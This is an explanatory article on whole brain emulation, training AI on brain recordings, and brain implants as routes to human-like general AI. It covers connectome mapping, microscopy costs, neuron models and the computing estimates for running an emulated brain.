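# Brain simulation and brain implants as routes to human-like artificial general intelligence

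## Why the brain is proposed as a model for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, including tasks its makers did not build it for. Most laboratories pursuing it rely on conventional AI, which is trained on text, images, code and tasks, without brain data or copied brain structure. A much smaller group of researchers want to start from the human brain, by copying one in software, by training AI on recordings of brain activity, or by using implants that connect brains to computers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on copying the brain in software.

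The human brain is the one undisputed case of human-level general intelligence. A physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms can evidently have such intelligence, and researchers who want to build it have a working example to copy or learn from. Copying is attractive because a good enough copy should work even if nobody understands why. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) add a safety motive. They write that humans are "the only known agents capable of general intelligence", and that people also cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely, grasp what a speaker means and cooperate. They attribute these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and so look to both for ideas about safer AI.

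That leaves open what to take from the brain. Mineault and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a brain solves, the algorithm and internal representations it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. Researchers who build simulations from cells and their chemistry are betting on the machinery, while those who train AI on brain recordings are betting that the representations are the part worth copying.

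### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Most neurons in the human brain send signals as spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel along a thin fibre called the axon. Neurons in the human cortex often fire 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. An axon passes its signal to another neuron at a synapse, a junction less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, where the sending cell releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire.

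Plasticity is the change in connections between neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. Synapses change within minutes, while axons and the branches that receive their signals remodel over days or weeks. In neuromodulation, substances such as dopamine, serotonin and hundreds of small protein-like molecules (neuropeptides) alter how neurons respond to their ordinary inputs. In worms, where biologists have studied neuropeptides closely, their effects last from seconds to hours. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which in a nervous system.

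The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has fewer than a billion. The estimate comes from a 2009 count of four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reworked the statistics and found that four brains support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely could find, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, who helped develop the counting method, defended the original number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The dispute matters little for brain modelling, since a project that could handle 61 billion neurons could probably handle 99 billion.

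Synapse counts are much less certain. The most precise one covers only the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) took samples from its four main regions in autopsied brains, stained the synapses, and estimated their density and the volume of each region. They estimated a total of 164 trillion, give or take 17%, and BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists a similar figure of 150 trillion. For the whole brain, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion, while Zanichelli and colleagues give a much wider range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Popular accounts often use the bottom of that range (Scientific American's *The brain, solved* has "some 100 trillion"), which is probably too low, since Tang and colleagues found more than that in the neocortex alone.

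### How researchers measure a brain

Every existing method of recording brain activity falls far short of the ideal, which would be to capture every spike of every neuron in the brain for as long as researchers wanted.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It can record for days and samples 250 to more than 1,000 times a second, which is faster than neurons usually fire. But the skull and scalp blur the signal, so each reading sums the activity of millions of neurons across a centimetre or more, mostly near the brain's surface. Blinks and eye movements can produce signals 10 to 100 times larger than those from the brain.

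Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, including deep structures, but it measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Active neurons use up oxygen, extra blood flows in to replace it, and the scanner detects the change. Even at a resolution of one cubic millimetre, which is finer than in most studies, each point averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The blood response also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single image of someone listening to speech can reflect more than 20 words. The person has to lie still during the scan.

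Recording single neurons in a living person requires surgery. The Utah array, a grid of 96 stiff silicon electrodes, has kept working in some patients for years, though it usually distinguishes well under 150 neurons. Neuropixels probes, thin shafts with 384 recording channels, have recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time from one insertion, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes during brain operations. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Even these small samples can be informative. In one study of three patients, researchers found single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to the meanings of words. Still, 100 neurons is only about one in every 860 million in the brain, and all of them lie close to the electrode. Zanichelli and colleagues see no way to scale these recordings up to the whole brain, because it would take an unworkable number of implants and the tissue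 would react badly to so many punctures.

Microscopes do far better in animals. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that lights up when calcium rushes into a firing cell, then film the cells, usually through a window in the skull. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. But calcium signals lag behind spikes and often blur several together, and brain tissue scatters light, so even the deepest-reaching microscopes reach only about 1.3 millimetres down. Voltage imaging tracks the electrical change itself and can resolve single spikes, but the bright light it needs harms the cells and usually limits sessions to minutes. Neither method can currently be used in people at single-neuron resolution, for ethical reasons and because both depend so heavily on genetic engineering.

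Electron microscopy can map the brain's wiring, but only in dead tissue. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Mistakes can occur at many points, because one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images when the slices are 20 nanometres apart. The largest human sample mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. It is about 0.00007% of a brain and contains some 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and its data takes up 1.4 petabytes. Reviewers had fully checked 104 of the cells in the original release.

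Even a perfect set of such electron microscopy images would reveal little about molecules, such as which neurotransmitter a cell releases or which receptors are at a given synapse. Those details help determine how strong a connection is. The images also capture only a single moment, so they don't show how the connections were changing.

### Wiring from the dead, activity from the living

A laboratory can slice and image preserved brain tissue for years, with as many microscopes as it can afford, so mapping a large brain's wiring is a problem of money and scale. But activity can be recorded only while the brain is alive, and the obstacles are the scattering of light, the damage electrodes do, and ethical limits on what can be done to a person.

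As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm that has only 300. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) calculates that sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points each second. By his figures, the best optical recordings, all in animals, sample a million cells about 20 times a second, which falls short by a factor of nearly a million. Zanichelli and colleagues go further and call complete single-neuron recording of a human brain "permanently out of reach". "Permanently" is a strong word for a technological forecast, though the physical limits behind it are real.

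Evidence is mixed on how well a brain's wiring predicts its activity. Holler and colleagues (2021) showed that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so at least some function can be inferred from structure. But Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often did not go where the wiring diagram predicted, because some chemical messages bypass synapses. A working model of a human brain would therefore have to estimate most of its activity from structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

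### Simulation and emulation

Because the data are this patchy, it matters what a model of a brain has captured. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not its inner workings resemble the original's. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail.

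Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could pick up the writer's style and opinions and produce convincing new entries, which makes it a simulation, possibly a very good one. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there was none.

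A diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages, so no amount of training on those pages can determine which brain wrote them. A model trained on the pages will tend to do well on questions like those the diary covers and to fail on new ones.

The definition's phrase "at some chosen level of detail" leaves open whether an emulation must include individual ion channels, or hormones, or only neurons and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate quantity to be measured against the biological brain, so a model can be called an emulation without being accurate. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons.

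The meaning of "brain simulation" is not quite settled, even among the people who proposed the definition. Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, writes in his later essay that language models are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping wings. That difference would not matter under the report's definition, which only requires a simulation to produce the right outputs. Schons also thinks any viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and at least some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these.

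### The three proposals and their opponents

Whole brain emulation would map a brain's structure, use recorded activity to set the model's parameters, and run the result on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008. Schons now guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, with very wide error bars.

Brain imitation learning would train an artificial network to match both recorded brain activity and ordinary data, without copying the brain's structure. The idea has no clear starting date. Mineault and colleagues included the use of brain data to fine-tune AI in a 2024 catalogue of proposals that often existed only as white papers, blog posts and short presentations.

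**Implants.** A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Some people hope to use BCIs to map sensory input and to connect human minds to AI. The best-known company in the field is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016.

Critics argue that conventional methods will produce general AI first, that a copy of the brain would lose something essential, that recordings do not connect a system's symbols to the world through the senses, or that human-style intelligence is the wrong goal. Some of these arguments are older than the proposals. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could come to stand for anything outside it.

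## Copying a human brain in software

Whole brain emulation is the most literal of the three proposals, which its supporters see as an advantage because a team copying a brain would not need a theory of intelligence. According to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the team would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If both are right, the simulation should behave like the brain, even if nobody can explain how. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythms that some researchers think bind separate features into a single concept. If those rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce them without anybody programming them in. Similarly, a program that emulates an old games console reproduces its processor and memory, and can then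 run games that the program's author has never seen.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the builders would need some understanding of the brain, including which properties of a synapse to measure, what normal brain activity looks like so that they can test the copy, and how small the simulated parts must be. The roadmap's crucial assumption is *scale separation*, which means that above some size a system's behaviour stops depending on the details below it. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a chip's output from its logic operations and ignore the exact currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it, because nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If the brain also lacks it, emulation is infeasible.

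The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where the organisers held an informal poll on this point. Most participants placed the cut-off somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks currents and chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to represent individual protein complexes. These were informed guesses, and nobody has settled the question since.

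The purpose of the copy determines how much of a brain it must preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which can behave and learn as human beings do, from an individual emulation, which also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A generic emulation is enough for AGI. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because their builders will probably have to pool data from many brains.

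### From a preserved brain to a wiring diagram

The mapping starts with a dead, chemically preserved brain. Technicians divide it into blocks because no microscope can image a whole human brain at the required resolution. Neuroscientists routinely preserve and cut small samples, but a whole brain is much larger and leaves far less room for damage, since every cut severs branches of neurons that software must later match across the gap.

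The next step is either the electron microscopy described earlier or expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Light microscopes cannot resolve details much smaller than 200 nanometres, and many structures in the brain are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. But if the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, a detail 20 nanometres wide becomes 320 nanometres wide, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Expanded tissue also takes fluorescent labels that mark particular proteins, whereas an electron microscope produces only grey images.

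With electron microscopy, the most laborious step is correcting errors made by the tracing software, which sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges several into one. Schons reports that checking a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches, can take 40 hours or more. For the cubic millimetre of human cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues report over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. The actual time would probably be longer, because such a small sample cuts off most of each neuron's long branches.

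The plan's feasibility has therefore depended on automating this step, and there has been progress. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, learned what a plausible neuron looks like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. It can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours.

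The non-profit E11 Bio tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 marker proteins, giving each neuron something like a barcode. If a branch disappears and a fragment with the same barcode appears farther along, software can join the two. In a piece of mouse hippocampus of about 0.01 cubic millimetres, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling in a single colour. The method requires getting the marker genes into the brain while the cells are alive, which would be much harder in a person than in a mouse.

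### Mouse and human tissue mapped so far

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the digital reconstructions of just over 1,700 of its axons. MICrONS, the project that mapped it, had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex while the mouse was alive, so this is one of the few datasets with wiring and activity from the same animal.

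The next goal is ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop the methods. In one of them, a team led by the Allen Institute plans to image up to ten cubic millimetres in five years with two 91-beam electron microscopes. Changes in the agency's funding in early 2025 seem to have disrupted a Harvard-led project of the same size, though its technical work appears to be continuing.

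The largest piece of human brain tissue mapped at the level of synapses is still the cubic millimetre from an epilepsy patient. SYNAPSE, a consortium of X-ray facilities, aims to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres, which is fine enough to show where cells lie and where long fibres run but much too coarse to show synapses.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Both figures are for small animals with small neurons. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. He calculates that a billion-dollar project would need a total cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. The cost per neuron has dropped by a factor of 165 in four decades and would have to drop by another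 factor of 10,000 to reach the human target, on neurons that are much harder to trace.

This now looks plausible for the mouse. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million, that proofreading the resulting map would cost $7 to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years. His essay puts the cost at $100 million in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another, and both figures depend on software taking over nearly all the proofreading.

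### How many microscopes a human brain would need

The imaging time is the number of points to image divided by the speed of the microscope. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points spaced 10 nanometres apart, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. The best multi-beam electron microscopes sustain up to about 200 million points a second. At that speed, one microscope would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, and 20 would need four years.

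Other estimates for the mouse are higher. The Wellcome Trust estimates 20 microscopes for about five years, or about 100 microscope-years. Extrapolating from the Allen Institute's project, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years.

A human brain, at 1,200 cubic centimetres, is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain. Imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years even on the lowest estimate, so finishing in a decade would require 19,000 electron microscopes, each costing between half a million and ten million dollars. Schons's simple extrapolation from the mouse puts the cost of a first human connectome at about a hundred billion dollars.

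Storing the images at two bytes per point would take about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human brain. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making the tracing less accurate, which would reduce the human brain images to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes.

Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but it has so far been slower. LICONN, the best current method for dense tracing, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. A microscope running all year at that pace would image 1.35 cubic millimetres, so a whole human brain would take it nearly 900,000 years.

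LICONN used an ordinary laboratory microscope, and much faster ones exist. ExA-SPIM collects 946 million points a second, about 56 times as many as LICONN, and costs $175,000 to $250,000 to build. If someone could combine LICONN's tissue preparation with optics that fast, the total would fall to around 16,000 microscope-years. Building 16,000 such microscopes to finish in one year would cost $2.8 to $4 billion, before staff, chemicals or storage.

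Nobody has built that combination. ExA-SPIM reaches its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron, and its makers are still working on lenses that would improve the resolution. Imaging several sets of proteins in turn would also multiply the time. A few billion dollars is therefore a reasonable target for engineers, but the cost with today's equipment would be closer to a hundred billion.

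### Davidad's proposal

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has the most detailed plan for doing this quickly. He wants human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding, partly so that emulated AI safety researchers could run at higher speed. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart, Anders Sandberg and others, he starts by arguing that a scan can leave out certain parts of the brain.

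People can react quickly, so the individual neurons involved must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Any other fast signal must be electrical, and in brain tissue a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane. Dalrymple concludes that the processing behind thought happens in membranes and synapses, and that a scan can ignore most of the rest, including the chemical tags on DNA and the cell's internal scaffolding.

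The argument is good, but it covers only fast processes. One reader objected that most of the thinking that people care about takes minutes or longer and may depend on changes in the synapses.

Dalrymple also thinks that emulating a brain takes more than the shapes and connections of its neurons, which many supporters of emulation assume are enough. Neurons' membranes are full of proteins that turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he expects at least dozens of importantly different kinds. A scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed throughout the cell. He gives about a 70% chance that these proteins will block the project, and a 30% chance that the brain's non-neuronal cells will.

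His solution is to label the proteins in expanded tissue with fluorescent barcodes. Laboratories could apply one set of labels, image it, wash it out and apply the next, or they could join several dyes into a single multicoloured tag. In 2024 a team used the first approach to image more than 20 different proteins in one specimen of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that staining would have to become orders of magnitude faster to do this for a whole brain.

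Dalrymple estimates that the microscopes needed to image a human central nervous system in ten years would cost $120 billion. Expanding its 1,400 cubic centimetres 11 times in each direction would give 1.9 cubic metres of tissue. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres of expanded tissue a second, so one microscope would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, at $200,000 each. LICONN's published figures imply that it images expanded tissue about 17 times as fast as Dalrymple assumed, so his estimate already looks too high. Mass production might reduce the cost further.

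X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, would be faster because they pass deep into tissue. Dalrymple assumes a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, which SYNAPSE reports having reached. He estimates that scanning would take about 3,000 years on one X-ray beamline, or a decade on 300 beamlines at a cost of $3 billion. X-rays can distinguish very few labels, so this route works only if software can predict a neuron's proteins from its shape and the size of its synapses. Dalrymple would test that by labelling proteins in samples from every region of the brain and looking for this relationship.

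Other estimates are lower still. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a meeting at which Logan Collins suggested that one optimised beamline could image a human brain in about a year, though tracing might need finer images and more time. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, thought a laboratory could scan every synapse within a year for under $100 million. That sum would buy about 500 of Dalrymple's microscopes. Informed estimates for the same job differ by a factor of a thousand, so nobody really knows what it will cost, and the low figures all depend on equipment that does not exist yet.

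### Turning a wiring diagram into working neurons

A connectome on its own does nothing. Each neuron in it needs an equation that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The simplest in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the whole cell as a single point with a single voltage:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. E is the resting voltage, which the cell returns to when it receives no input. I is the current flowing in through the synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how much a given current can change the voltage. τ (tau) is a time constant, and the larger it is, the more slowly the voltage responds. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the model sends a spike to every neuron downstream and resets V to E.

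Suppose E is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds and R is 100 megaohms. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamperes gives R × I = 30 millivolts. The voltage first climbs at 30/20 = 1.5 millivolts per millisecond, then more slowly as the leak grows. Without a threshold, it would level off at −40. It reaches −50 after 20 × ln(30/10), or about 22 milliseconds. The neuron then fires and starts again, producing about 45 spikes a second. With half the current, the neuron never fires because the voltage levels off at −55.

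The wiring diagram determines which neurons contribute to the current I. Each spike from one of these neurons adds a small positive or negative pulse of current, whose size depends on the synapse. A model of the whole brain therefore needs a strength for every synapse and values of E, R, τ and the threshold for every neuron.

Real neurons branch like trees, and the voltage differs from one branch to another. A *multi-compartment* model divides the neuron into segments, gives each segment its own voltage equation, and lets current flow between neighbours. Many of these models also use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the opening and closing of the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane. These equations produce spikes without a threshold rule. A multi-compartment model can also show that two signals may have a different effect when they arrive on the same branch than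 when they arrive on separate branches, whereas a point neuron just adds them up. Such models need more computing and have many more unknowns. Schons says that a simple digital neuron has at least hundreds of parameters and a detailed one often has millions.

These equations have a long record in the laboratory. The difficulty is finding the right numbers to put into them. Researchers usually adjust the numbers until the model's activity resembles recordings from a living brain, but quite different settings can produce similar activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2020 model from the Allen Institute with about 52,000 detailed neurons from mouse visual cortex. Its makers tuned the connections, layer by layer, until the neurons fired at realistic rates, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions. But in 2023, another study found that the model did not match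 a different kind of measurement, the currents flowing at different depths of the cortex. The researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback connections to make it match.

Randal Koene focuses mainly on this problem. Carboncopies, the foundation he works with, lists him as a contributor to the 2008 roadmap. At the 2023 workshop, he argued that emulation will come sooner if researchers put *system identification* ahead of collecting more data. System identification means working out a component's rules from its inputs and outputs. Trying every combination of settings is impractical, since even 20 parameters with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. Small errors in billions of parts may also add up. Koene therefore wants agreed measures of success and separate data for testing, and he would begin with artificial systems whose workings are fully known.

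The workshop designed such a test, called the neural pretty-printer. It would convert an artificial neural network into a realistic-looking tangle of simulated neurons, produce fake microscope images of the tangle, and check whether the scanning software could recover the original network. Dalrymple suggests a biological version in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Laboratories can grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, thin enough to record every cell while the clump is alive. They could then scan the same clump after death and check whether a model built from the scan alone reproduces the recorded activity. This seems the most useful experiment proposed in this area, because it directly tests whether structure is enough to predict activity in human cells. Dalrymple found nobody trying it when he looked in 2023.

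### What would count as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on seven scales, and label the top of those scales a "minimal brain emulation".

| | Lowest entry | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
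| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Multiple compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time steps | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or less |

The list is demanding, even though it is called "minimal". A model with a perfect human connectome and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons would fail to meet it, as do all existing models of worms and flies, most of which cannot learn.

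The list also goes further than the evidence. The paper itself notes that only experiments can show which biological details matter. If a simpler model thought and learned as people do, it would be strange to reject it for having too few compartments. But for now the list is a useful check on claims to have "simulated a human brain".

### The computing needed to run it

A moderately detailed model might have 86 billion neurons, each with five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses, all updated 10,000 times a second. Each neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations per update, so the neurons together need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each synapse takes about eight operations per update if its strength varies with recent use but it has no long-term learning, so the synapses together need 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, 98% of it for synapses. Schons gives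 a similar figure of about 10¹⁹.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain model needs. Its advertised speed is much higher but relies on circuits for multiplying large matrices, which suit artificial neural networks better than brain models. Dividing the number of operations a second the brain model needs by 67 trillion gives about 200,000 GPUs.

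Moving the data would be a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads all of them 10,000 times a second, it has to move 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the simulation would need 9 million H100s.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons typically fire only a few times a second, so no new spike would have arrived for nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far the synapse has decayed since the last one. This could cut the arithmetic 10- to 50-fold and the memory traffic by much more. The upper end is uncertain because nobody has measured how long it would take to pass spikes between so many chips.

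The remaining requirement is to keep every synapse in memory. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes. The extra variables for long-term learning would roughly double that, giving a range of about 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the brain's state would take 37,500 to 62,500 of them.

Lower estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs assume compression. Storing most of the synaptic values with half as many digits reduces 5 petabytes to about 3.5, which needs about 44,000 GPUs. Reducing the total to 2 petabytes or 1, which would need 25,000 or 12,500 GPUs, requires also deleting the weakest half or more of the synapses. Many synapses are weak, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing so many of them. Newer hardware is a safer way to reduce the number of GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a more recent Nvidia chip with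 288 gigabytes of memory, and about 10,000 to 17,000 of those could hold the full 3 to 5 petabytes without compression.

All these numbers depend on how detailed the simulation is. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple spiking neurons, although the figures in their table multiply to 10¹⁹. For a model with detailed electrical compartments they estimated 10²², about 700 times the modern figure used here. If emulation requires simulating the chemistry inside each cell, their estimate rises to 10²⁵ or more, far beyond any existing computer.

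### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest is the Digital Twin Brain, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran on about 14,000 GPUs. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran at 1/120th of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. According to Schons, the GPUs spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another, and the arithmetic was not the main cause of the delay.

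This was a test of computing and provides very little evidence about whether emulation works. The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, which cannot show individual cells, let alone synapses. The simulated neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, five to ten times fewer than real ones.

An earlier simulation by a Japanese group covered only the cerebellum but came closer to reproducing a recognisable function. The model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It used a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire equation and connected the neurons at random, with probabilities taken from anatomy. It reproduced some of the activity behind a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, with one key type of neuron firing 50 to 80 times a second, as it does in animals. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944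 processors.

Both projects suggest that hardware is the easier half of the problem. The Fudan team's model had the right number of neurons but lacked data on how a real brain connects them.

### Connecting it to a body

An emulated brain needs a source of input and something to control. The usual plan is a simulated body in a simulated world, though a robot would also work. Software turns light, sound and touch into the spikes that would travel along the sensory nerves, and turns spikes from the motor nerves into movement. The body also has to send internal signals such as hunger, breathing and the stretch of each muscle.

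Sandberg and Bostrom expect simulating a body and its surroundings to be one of the easier steps. They estimate about 10¹⁴ operations a second for a body with some 600 realistic muscles, and several times that for surroundings that would fool all the senses. Together that is less than a thousandth of their estimate for the simplest brain model with spiking neurons. Early emulations could use much less computation, since video-game engines already provide passable sight and sound.

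They assume, though, that a few well-chosen signals can stand in for most of the body. Standing and walking depend on a constant exchange between nerves and muscles, and small errors in the simulated muscles could make the brain's learned commands produce the wrong movements. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a newly started emulation may need time to get used to its body. An emulation that cannot learn might therefore never walk.

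## Training AI on recordings of brain activity

In *WBE and DRL*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2018) describes brain imitation learning as a middle way between emulation, which would copy everything in one brain, and conventional AI, which copies nothing from any brain. Gwern credits a Reddit user called starspawn0 with spotting this option about a year earlier. The method trains a network on recordings of brain activity from people who are looking at pictures, listening to stories or playing games. The network imitates brains in general, so nobody has to scan or copy any particular one.

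The simplest version uses eye movements. A network that learns to predict where drivers look doesn't have to discover from scratch which parts of a road scene matter. EEG recordings could serve as an extra description of a piece of music. fMRI recordings could push a network to divide work among its parts as the brain does among its regions. If two pictures produce similar brain responses, the network could learn to treat them as similar in meaning.

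Gwern's more ambitious version uses many people. Researchers would show the same images to a group and adjust a shared network slightly towards each person's brain responses in turn. Because each brain is a variation on a common design, individual quirks should roughly cancel out while the shared features accumulate. Gwern hoped the result would generalise better than a standard network and learn from fewer examples, as people do.

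### Why it might arrive before emulation

Scanning a whole brain and running the copy are both huge jobs, while deep learning was already powerful and efficient by 2018 without any brain data. Gwern therefore thinks a network that imitates brains could plausibly reach AGI long before anyone emulates a whole brain. Gwern also expected the data to become plentiful as brain imaging improved and virtual-reality headsets with eye tracking collected thousands of hours of data from players for free.

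The comparison with emulation still looks right. But if deep learning does so well without brain data, engineers need a good reason to pay for it. Gwern partly concedes this, writing that the early experiments did not necessarily beat other methods at anything, and that a simpler approach with far more ordinary data would usually work. Gwern was impressed that the experiments worked at all, since EEG seemed unlikely to help classify images or music.

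A later forum post, *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* ("ems" are emulated minds), concludes that neural networks are flexible enough to carry out human-like thinking, because large language models behave in fairly human ways despite an architecture quite unlike the brain's. The post ranks three ways of acquiring intelligence from hardest to easiest: trial and error in a simulated world, imitating what people do or write, and *distillation*, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's internal activity as well as its answers. It proposes using the human brain as the teacher, with implanted electrodes supplying the internal activity. Engineers would build a network of modules laid out roughly like the brain's regions and train each module on recordings from the corresponding region.

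Distillation works well between networks because engineers can read every number inside the teacher and calculate how each one affects the output. The post lists complete information about at least part of the teacher as a requirement, but no implant provides that for a brain, so the analogy is weaker than it sounds. The author acknowledges that some important brain structures lie deep under others and that memory and learning change over time, but thinks a human-level model without long-term memory would still be very useful.

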